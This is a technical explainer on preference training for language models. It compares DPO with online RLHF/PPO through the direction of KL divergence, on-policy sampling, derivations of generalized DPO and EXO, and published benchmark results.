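# DPO and online RLHF compared: does the direction of the KL divergence or on-policy sampling explain the difference?

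## Preference training and the two directions of KL divergence

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. DPO fits the model to a fixed collection of these judgements. Online RLHF first uses them to train a second model to score responses, then has the language model write its own responses and adjusts it based on their scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In theory the two methods have the same best solution, but in practice they often produce different results. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a textbook chapter on DPO and related methods, reports a common view that the best performance these methods can reach is lower than that of online methods. One explanation for the difference rests on the Kullback–Leibler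 (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which behaves differently depending on the direction in which it is measured. The rival explanations concern whose responses the model trains on, how training treats bad responses, which responses the data contain, and the use of a separate scoring model.

### From comparisons to a target policy

A language model can be treated as a policy π that assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y to a prompt. The formulas here leave out the prompt, which stays fixed. Preference training usually starts after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good responses and train the model to make them more probable by minimizing the average of −log π(y) over the collection. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, π₀.

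The next ingredient is the preference pair. In the standard pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt and a human labeller marks one as preferred. Another AI model can take the labeller's place. To get from comparisons to scores, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which each response has a hidden reward r(y) and only the difference between two rewards matters:

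P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and when the rewards differ by 2, the higher-reward response has an 88% chance. The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers often build it by adding a layer that outputs a single number to the fine-tuned language model, and train it by minimizing −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one.

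Online RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

E_π denotes an average over responses drawn from the policy. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and β sets its strength. The penalty serves two purposes. First, it keeps the policy closer to the reference because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Second, it prevents a degenerate optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that plain reward maximization puts all the probability on the single best response, or on the few that tie for best, even with a flawless reward model and perfect exploration.

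With the penalty in place, the optimum has a closed form:

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This q is the target policy. For any two responses a and b, Z cancels from the ratio:

q(a)/q(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

In the target policy, two responses with the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference policy, however small β is. But with β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings tend to specify a target with a single peak. A trained model whose responses vary little may therefore be matching its target accurately. This cannot by itself explain a difference between DPO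 and PPO, because in theory they share the same target.

The closed form also shows what kind of problem RLHF is. Rearranged, it reads r(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective takes three lines:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

= E_π[ β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

= β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q).

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ q), the reverse KL. Korbak and colleagues stated this for language models in 2022, drawing on older work that treats control as a form of statistical inference. The equivalence depends on the KL penalty in J, so it does not hold for training recipes that omit the penalty. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that many recipes for training on automatically checked answers do omit it, including those for the recent models GLM-5 and Kimi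 K3.

### What PPO and REINFORCE do with each sample

The target is hard to sample from even though its formula is known, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Online methods avoid computing this sum by sampling responses from the policy being trained. The reward model scores each response, and the response's share of the KL penalty, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), is subtracted from that score. The advantage is the result minus a baseline, which is an estimate of what the policy would usually get.

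REINFORCE, a 1992 method that *Back to Basics* (2024) revisits for learning from human feedback, simply multiplies the advantage by the gradient of log π(y), the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. The update makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Online training therefore also has a negative gradient, which acts on poor responses the policy has just produced.

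PPO is a more efficient version of the same idea. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to allow several update steps on each batch of samples, which plain policy gradients handle badly. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the batch was drawn; for a language model, an action is usually one token. With the typical clipping range of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once the ratio passes 1.2, and decreases in a bad action's probability once it drops below 0.8. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping scored 0.82 on a normalized scale, against −0.39 for the same updates without any limit. Clipping restrains how much the policy changes in each round of updates, while the KL penalty restrains its total distance from the reference policy.

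### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO needs neither the sampling nor the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the rearranged closed form, in which the reward equals β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) plus β log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z drops out, and with it the sum nobody can compute. What remains is a statement about the target policy alone:

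P(a preferred to b) = σ( β log(q(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(q(b)/π₀(b)) ).

The last step is to put the trainable policy π in the place of q and fit it to the recorded preferences. The quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the implicit reward. Writing m for the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

L_DPO = −E[ log σ(m) ],

where the average runs over the fixed data set. Dropping β log Z costs nothing in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

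The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ(−m) × (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)) ].

Training steps go against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred response and the second, −∇log π(y_l), lowers that of the rejected response. The second term is DPO's negative gradient. The factor σ(−m) weights each pair by how badly the policy ranks it. It starts at 0.5, when the policy and reference are identical, and falls to 0.12 when the margin m reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

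However, the loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 5, the margin still grows by 4β and the loss goes down. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert shows a training run on a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the margin widens while the preferred responses can become less likely.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Their proof uses the population version of the DPO loss, which has true preference probabilities in place of a finite sample of labels, and it puts no restriction on the form of the policy. The result therefore does not cover real training, which uses limited data and a particular network.

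The same paper describes a way for DPO to go wrong. Suppose labellers always prefer one response to another. Bradley–Terry can only fit this with an infinite gap in reward, and the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β. Small samples make the problem common: a response that people prefer 80% of the time may win every one of a handful of comparisons. The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

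L_IPO = E[ ( log( π(y_w)π₀(y_l) / (π(y_l)π₀(y_w)) ) − 1/(2β) )² ].

The logarithm equals m/β, so for a pair with a consistent label the loss is lowest when the margin is one half. Under DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss.

### Forward and reverse KL on five responses

For the target q and a policy π, the two divergences are

forward KL: KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π(y)),

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)).

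Forward KL divergence averages over the target's responses, while reverse KL divergence averages over the policy's own. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL divergence, since its loss equals KL(data ‖ π) plus a constant, with the collected responses as the target.

The two directions of KL divergence can rank policies differently. Suppose there are only five possible responses and the target favours the first and the last. Policy P1 spreads its probability evenly over all five, while P2 puts nearly all of it on the first.

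| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| P1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| P2 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.55 |

The even spread, P1, is closer to the target in forward KL, and the concentrated policy, P2, is closer in reverse KL. Most of P2's forward KL comes from the fifth response, which has probability 0.45 under the target but 0.02 under P2, and so contributes 0.45 × log(0.45/0.02), or 1.40. The same response contributes −0.06 to P2's reverse KL, where its weight is only 0.02. P1, by contrast, puts 60% of its probability on three responses that together make up 10% of the target, and these add 1.10 to its reverse KL.

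This pattern is why forward KL is called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, describes the limiting case, in which forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something the target contains, while a response the policy never produces contributes zero to reverse KL. Collapsing to a single mode can still be penalized under reverse KL, because the probability removed from one response has to go to others, so the paper's claim that a policy can collapse without penalty is too strong. A policy that always gave the first response would have an infinite forward KL and a reverse KL of 0.80, slightly worse than that of P1's even spread.

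The disagreement also depends on the policy not reaching the target. Both divergences are zero when policy and target are identical and positive otherwise, so minimizing either one gives the same policy if the policy can represent the target and training converges. The resulting policies are also similar when both divergences are small. By Pinsker's inequality, the policy's probability for any response differs from the target's by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is 0.10 at a divergence of 0.02. *TMPO* presents this bound as a guarantee that reverse KL cannot offer, but the inequality holds in both directions.

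If P1 and P2 were the only policies available, the direction of the KL divergence would determine the outcome. Accordingly, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO amounts to a forward-KL fit, base their case on networks that cannot match the target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes mode collapse to reverse KL combined with a policy family that does not contain the target. The direction can also matter when training stops early, because the two divergences can change a partly trained policy in different ways.

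### The penalty and the fit

Researchers also use "forward" and "reverse" in a separate debate about the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The standard penalty is KL(π ‖ π₀), which many papers call reverse KL. Some researchers have instead tried KL(π₀ ‖ π), which they call forward KL. Their experiments change the target policy, so they don't address the DPO question, which is how a policy approaches a given target.

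Using KL(π₀ ‖ π) as the penalty instead changes the optimum. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives π(y) = β π₀(y) / (c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. This formula no longer contains an exponential, and the new optimum need not cover more modes than the old one. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) add, on the project page for the conference version of their paper, that the gradient under this penalty is not a forward-KL gradient either.

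Results from swapping the direction of the KL penalty are mixed. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with the standard penalty on problems with automatically checkable answers produced a single style of solution, while those trained with the swapped penalty produced several. The swapped penalty also led to more correct answers, on both single and repeated attempts. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the standard penalty worked better for mathematical reasoning with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because the swapped penalty kept the output more random than was useful. Neither result bears directly on the comparison between DPO and PPO.

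KL divergence has a third use, unrelated to the target. One variant in the original PPO paper penalizes KL(old policy ‖ new policy) between successive rounds of training to keep each update small.

DPO and standard RLHF penalize KL divergence in the same direction, so the direction of the penalty cannot explain why they differ. RLHF penalizes KL(π ‖ π₀) explicitly, and DPO's loss is derived from the closed-form optimum of the same objective. If KL direction matters here, it must be through how each method fits its policy to that optimum.

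## How large the gap is between DPO and PPO on benchmarks

DPO outperformed PPO in their first published comparison. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested both on three writing tasks, using models of at most 6 billion parameters. In the first task, a small model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores.

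That plot is also relevant to the KL explanation. A policy that earns more reward than another without diverging further from the reference policy has a higher J, and is therefore closer to the target in reverse KL, for any value of β. PPO therefore did worse on the quantity it minimizes, which poor optimization could explain but a preference for reverse KL could not.

The second task was summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4, as judge, rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When human raters compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

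The third task, dialogue, produced no real comparison between DPO and PPO. Rafailov and colleagues could not find a prompt or sampling temperature that made a publicly available PPO model beat an untuned base model. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did at least as well as this stand-in.

### PPO with better tuning

A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether PPO's poor results in academic work came from the way researchers ran it. They started with a basic version that used batches of 64 responses and made three changes:

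- Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread.
- Larger batches, 512 responses by default, make each update less noisy.
- A moving-average reference lets the reference policy slowly follow the policy in training, so the KL penalty no longer ties the model to its starting point.

The table shows the effect on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpful and harmless dialogue, and on two collections of competitive programming problems. A separate reward model scored the dialogue. The programming scores are the share of problems the model solved within 5 attempts (APPS) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContest).

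| Each PPO row adds to the one above | HH-RLHF, reward | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| Larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

In dialogue, basic PPO achieved nearly all of the gain. On APPS, it more than halved the fine-tuned model's success rate, and PPO only overtook that model with larger batches. Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, an automatic scorer labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. It solved 34.2% of the same APPS problems, far more than basic PPO but fewer than tuned PPO, so whether DPO or PPO appears better depends on which version of PPO is used.

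With all three changes, PPO reached a reward of 0.718 on HH-RLHF, compared with 0.611 for ordinary DPO. Iterative DPO reached 0.678, closing about three-fifths of the gap. Direct comparisons of their responses were less decisive. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response on 42 of 100 queries and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

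The gap looked much larger on SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Before preference training, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters gave safe responses 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. But much of the difference depended on the starting model and the data. When Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the data set's safe responses, DPO reached 71.8%. When they also removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, it reached 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised the rate to 99.9%, but the resulting model's responses scored well below PPO's for helpfulness.

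PPO was also sensitive to the data. When trained on the filtered pairs, PPO was much less helpful than DPO and slightly less safe, with a safety rate of 94.9%, though the two runs may have started from different models. After the filtering, the reward model rewarded only safety, and the PPO-trained model often declined to answer.

DPO's worst results were on code. On CodeContest's test problems, the fine-tuned Code Llama model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2%, with ten final submissions allowed per problem. PPO raised this to 22.4%. Iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%, and ordinary DPO lowered it to zero because the model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues blame DPO's failures on responses that the preference data do not contain. The score of zero shows that this training run broke down, so it is little evidence of how far a working DPO model would trail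 PPO. PPO did not always help. After PPO training, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% it solved before.

### The same preference data for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a smaller gap in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter fine-tuned version of Llama 2. For each of five preference data sets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, and they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

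PPO scored higher than DPO on all five data sets, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points out of 100. The average difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant, though it was close to the variation between runs. The paper gives two scores for PPO with the same setup and data, 62.2 and 61.7.

The gaps in individual categories are larger than the average gap and go in both directions. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but that lead came entirely from one data set, the votes of volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The volunteers had often preferred toxic responses. When trained on their votes, DPO scored 67.3 for safety and PPO scored 79.4. On the other four data sets, PPO's safety score was slightly lower than DPO's on average.

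Both studies compared DPO and PPO on the HH-RLHF data set. Xu and colleagues found a clear advantage for PPO when a reward model scored the responses, while Ivison and colleagues found a difference of only 0.1 points on their benchmarks. The studies also used different models and settings, so the different measures may not be the only reason the results differ. But a reward model trained on preferences measures something close to what PPO optimizes, whereas most of the benchmarks test skills that preference training barely changes. For example, Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on 14 data sets, and none changed the score for factual knowledge by more than a point.

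The data mattered much more than the algorithm. The average score was 56.8 before preference training and between 51.5 and 61.0 after DPO, depending on the data set. The best results came from UltraFeedback, in which an AI model rates responses on several qualities separately. Switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added 1.2 points, and replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one added another 0.6. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training then lowered the average by 0.4.

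Prompts and reward models had more effect on specific skills. The larger reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%. With prompts from the benchmark's own training set, accuracy reached 62%, up from 46% before preference training. PPO can use such prompts without new preference labels, but DPO needs a labelled pair of responses for each one.

Results were similar on a newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. One sentence in the paper describes DPO as the better method here, but PPO's reported scores are higher.

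PPO needed much more training time to achieve these gains. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took 9 hours with DPO, compared with three days with PPO, plus about 10 hours for PPO's reward model.

### Recipes that use both

Developers can use both methods. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes training in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and online reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ai2 first used PPO for the last stage, then switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the largest model. GRPO is an online method that compares several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. The report describes consistent gains from the online stage.

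Ai2 kept the same order of stages for *Olmo 3* (2025). Its DPO stage relied on a large difference in quality within each pair. According to Lambert, the preferred responses came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Neither came from the model being trained, so this stage was fully offline. It was also short compared with fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 200,000 preference pairs for the version that reasons before answering, compared with 2.3 million fine-tuning examples.

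Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that went through a short DPO run and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, with more fine-tuning in between. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 build on supervised training and online reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that a preference stage using APO, a relative of DPO, raised the model's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53% to 70%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about five more correct answers.

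*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gives the most detailed stage-by-stage figures. Both models went through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then DPO. The smaller model's DPO stage was entirely online, meaning the model generated all the responses it trained on, and another AI model judged them. The larger model had a round of offline DPO, then an online round on about the same number of prompts. On the benchmarks that guided development, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's average by 2.0 points and the larger model's by 3.1. DPO then added 5.5 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger one.

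But on six benchmarks that the developers had set aside, DPO's gains shrank to 2.4 and 0.7 points, while reinforcement learning's held up at 2.0 and 2.5. DPO's largest gains were in conversation. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares chat responses, DPO raised the larger model's score from 25.9 to 59.4, while average response length on chat benchmarks nearly doubled.

Xu, Turki and colleagues also started several methods from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. The starting model scored 80.2, compared with 80.0 after offline DPO, 86.1 after online DPO and 85.8 after reinforcement learning. Online DPO did as well as reinforcement learning even though it used only a general judgement of helpfulness, while reinforcement learning directly rewarded the model for following instructions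 of this kind.

This suggests that the gap comes more from the difference between offline and online training than from the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning. But the offline pairs came from a pool of 24 models and a different judge scored them, so the two DPO runs differed in more than whose responses they used.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO on a much narrower task, adjusting audio settings on request. It found that DPO often broke the required output format when β was low, whereas GRPO always followed it, even with no KL penalty. GRPO had an advantage in this test because its training immediately penalized any formatting error.

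### Why the scores cannot identify a cause

The gain from a training stage depends on the stages before it. Online DPO added 5.9 points on IFEval when Xu, Turki and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuned model, but only 3.8 when they applied it after reinforcement learning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) argues that one cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages by testing a single sequence, so it compares five training paths, including DPO before GRPO and GRPO before DPO.

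Starting both methods from the same model solves that problem but leaves another, since DPO and PPO differ in many ways at once.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | A fixed collection, often from other models | The policy's own, written during training |
| Prompts | Only those with a labelled pair | Any, including unlabelled ones |
| Loss | Logistic loss on the margin | Clipped policy gradient with a KL penalty |
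| Negative gradient | Acts on the rejected response in each pair | Acts on the policy's own below-baseline responses |
| Fit to the target | Forward KL, on one disputed account | Reverse KL |
| Reward | Implicit in the policy | A separate model or an automatic checker |
| Tuning | Few settings | Many more, including batch size and baseline |
| Compute | Low | Several times higher |

DPO and PPO also had different target policies in both 2024 studies. Ivison and colleagues tuned each method separately and set β to 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO. With these values, a reward gap that multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7 in PPO's target multiplies them by about 22,000 in DPO's. Xu, Fu and colleagues used 0.1 for both methods, but their PPO runs updated the reference model during training, which changed the target. Neither study therefore tests whether the two methods reach different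 policies when they have the same target.

Comparing iterative DPO with ordinary DPO does not isolate a cause either, because iterative DPO changes the source of the training responses and often also the labeler and the reference model.

Ivison and colleagues came closer to changing only one thing when they tried to speed up PPO. They had the policy generate 512 responses at once instead of 64 but still updated it on 64 at a time, so the later updates used responses from a slightly older version of the policy. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost level with DPO's 61.0. The loss, the reward model and the number of updates stayed the same, so the result is weak evidence that fresh samples matter. But the 0.6-point drop is barely larger than the half-point difference between the two scores for the original setup.

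## The 2024 proof that DPO fits the optimal policy by forward KL

The main argument that DPO and PPO approach the target policy from opposite directions is a proof by Ji and colleagues, who extend the DPO loss from two responses to many. They show that its gradient approaches that of a forward KL divergence as the number of responses grows without limit. They also propose a reverse-KL counterpart, efficient exact optimization (EXO), which needs no reinforcement learning. Others have repeated the conclusion without its conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes DPO as optimizing forward KL, "the wrong direction". The guide also prints a formula for EXO on preference pairs that differs from the original and has the wrong sign, so minimizing it would make the rejected response more likely relative to the preferred one.

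### The loss with K responses

Suppose the reference policy writes K responses to a prompt, y_1 to y_K, and a reward model scores them all. Ji and colleagues split β into two factors, written here as β = τλ, where λ scales the rewards and τ scales the policy's log ratios. The rewards give each response a share

s(i) = exp(r(y_i)/λ) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/λ),

and the policy gives it a share

p(i) = (π(y_i)/π₀(y_i))^τ / Σ_j (π(y_j)/π₀(y_j))^τ.

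Each set of shares adds up to 1 over the K responses. The generalized DPO loss trains the policy's shares to predict the reward model's:

L_gDPO = −E[ Σ_i s(i) log p(i) ].

This is the ordinary DPO loss when K = 2 and the preferred response gets the whole label. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) gives a loss of the same form and recovers DPO by letting λ approach zero, which puts the whole label on the better of two responses.

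EXO uses the same shares but measures the mismatch the other way round:

L_EXO = E[ Σ_i p(i) log( p(i)/s(i) ) ].

Up to a constant, the generalized DPO loss is KL(s ‖ p) and the EXO loss is KL(p ‖ s). The difference matters even with K = 4 responses. Suppose the reward shares are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the policy's shares are 0.90, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04. The second response is as good as the first, but the policy's share for it is far smaller. Generalized DPO raises log π(y_i) in proportion to s(i) − p(i), which is 0.43 for the second response. EXO raises it in proportion to p(i) × [KL(p ‖ s) − log(p(i)/s(i))], which is only 0.07. Because EXO multiplies each response's update by the policy's current share, it is slow to recover a good response whose share is already small.

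Preference data usually contain two responses and a label, with no scores. For these, Ji and colleagues set the reward shares to 1 − ε for the preferred response and ε for the rejected one. Writing m for DPO's margin, with τ in place of β, the loss becomes

L_EXO-pair = E[ σ(m) log( σ(m)/(1 − ε) ) + σ(−m) log( σ(−m)/ε ) ].

The small constant ε, set to 0.001 in the experiments, keeps the loss finite. Standard DPO has no such smoothing, so the two methods differ in this as well as in the direction of the KL divergence.

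### The limit of many responses

The proof needs two more distributions. The first is the tempered policy, a blend of the trained policy and the reference policy:

π_τ(y) = π(y)^τ π₀(y)^(1−τ) / N,

where N makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second is the target policy with λ in place of β:

q_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z_λ.

Dividing the tempered policy by the reference policy gives π_τ(y)/π₀(y) = (π(y)/π₀(y))^τ / N. The constant N appears in both the numerator and the denominator of p(i) and cancels, so

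p(i) = [π_τ(y_i)/π₀(y_i)] / Σ_j [π_τ(y_j)/π₀(y_j)].

The K responses are independent samples from π₀, so averages over them approach averages under π₀ as K grows. For the denominator of p(i), divided by K, that average is

Σ_y π₀(y) × π_τ(y)/π₀(y) = Σ_y π_τ(y) = 1.

By the same reasoning, the denominator of s(i), divided by K, approaches Σ_y π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ), which is Z_λ. For large K, therefore,

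p(i) ≈ π_τ(y_i) / (K π₀(y_i)),

s(i) ≈ exp(r(y_i)/λ) / (K Z_λ) = q_λ(y_i) / (K π₀(y_i)).

Substituting these into the generalized DPO loss turns it into an average over samples from the reference policy:

L_gDPO ≈ −E[ (1/K) Σ_i (q_λ(y_i)/π₀(y_i)) log( π_τ(y_i)/π₀(y_i) ) ] + log K.

In the average, each response has weight π₀(y), which cancels the π₀ under q_λ. What remains is

L_gDPO ≈ −Σ_y q_λ(y) log( π_τ(y)/π₀(y) ) + log K

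= KL(q_λ ‖ π_τ) − KL(q_λ ‖ π₀) + log K.

Training changes only the first term, so the loss has the same gradient as the forward KL divergence KL(q_λ ‖ π_τ). This is Theorem 3.3 in the paper.

Theorem 3.2, the result for EXO, follows from the same substitutions. The factors of K cancel inside the logarithm, leaving

L_EXO ≈ E[ (1/K) Σ_i (π_τ(y_i)/π₀(y_i)) log( π_τ(y_i)/q_λ(y_i) ) ]

= Σ_y π_τ(y) log( π_τ(y)/q_λ(y) )

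= KL(π_τ ‖ q_λ).

This is a reverse KL divergence. Its gradient is −1/λ times the gradient of J, with π_τ in place of the policy and λ in place of β, by the identity that links RLHF's objective to reverse KL. EXO can obtain this gradient using samples from the reference policy because weighting them by π_τ/π₀ corrects for the fact that they were not drawn from the tempered policy.

Both derivations are correct, and they hold for any network at any point in training. But K may be too small for the limit to be a good approximation. K × p(i) approximates π_τ(y_i)/π₀(y_i), but it cannot exceed K, because p(i) cannot exceed 1. Suppose τ = 1 and training has made some response a thousand times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Its correct weight is 1,000, but with K = 8 the loss gives it at most 8. The reference policy would also rarely generate that response. Ji and colleagues used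 K = 4 and K = 8, and ordinary DPO uses K = 2.

### The tempered policy

The theorem for DPO concerns the tempered policy π_τ, which can differ greatly from the trained policy π that users would sample from. DPO multiplies the policy's log ratios by β and doesn't scale the rewards, so τ = β and λ = 1. Its tempered policy is proportional to π^β × π₀^(1−β). At β = 0.1, if the trained policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the reference policy does, the tempered policy makes it only about twice as likely, before normalization. PPO uses τ = 1 and λ = β, so its tempered policy is the trained policy itself.

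Ji and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that a policy of unlimited capacity that maximizes the tempered objective equals the ordinary target policy with β = τλ, so the split between τ and λ does not change the optimum. The split does matter for policies that fall short of the target. When comparing the two methods, Ji and colleagues set τ = 1 for simplicity and note that their results hold for other settings. The theorems do hold there, but the contrast between mode-covering and mode-seeking can largely disappear.

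The five-response example from the first section shows how. The target favoured the first and last responses, P1 was uniform, and P2 put 90% of its probability on the first response. We now assume the reference policy is also uniform, and temper the target and both policies by the same exponent τ.

| τ | Forward KL, P1 | Forward KL, P2 | Reverse KL, P1 | Reverse KL, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
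| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.0089 | 0.0094 | 0.0088 | 0.0090 |

Without tempering, forward KL favours P1 and reverse KL favours P2. At τ = 0.5, reverse KL is almost the same for P1 and P2. At τ = 0.1, which corresponds to DPO with β = 0.1, both directions favour P1 and give almost the same values.

There is a general reason for this. Tempering pulls both distributions toward the reference policy, and when two distributions are close, forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. With DPO's setting and rewards that vary by much less than 1, both divergences are approximately

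½ Var_π₀[ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ],

half the variance, over the reference policy's responses, of the gap between the reward and the implicit reward. In that regime, reversing the direction changes little, because either version fits the implicit reward to the true reward by something close to least squares. Real reward models often produce wider gaps, so the two directions need not agree in practice. But it takes large rewards to separate them, while at τ = 1 the separation depends on rewards divided by β.

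The same qualification applies to EXO. Ji and colleagues say it follows the same direction as reinforcement learning. This is true of the tempered objective for any τ, but of the ordinary RLHF objective only at τ = 1. In the table, reverse KL at τ = 0.1 ranks P1 first, whereas RLHF's own objective ranks P2 first. Ji and colleagues used τ = 0.1 or 0.5 in their main EXO experiments and tried other values only in side studies of how τ and λ affect the results.

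### Can a language model represent the target?

Even at τ = 1, the direction matters only if the policy fails to match the target, and Ji and colleagues attribute that failure to limited capacity. They illustrate this by fitting a curve with a single peak to a target with several, so the curve must either spread across the peaks or fit only one. A language model's distribution can have more than one peak. The model can begin half its responses with "Yes" and half with "No" and continue each differently, so having two peaks does not in itself make a target hard to fit.

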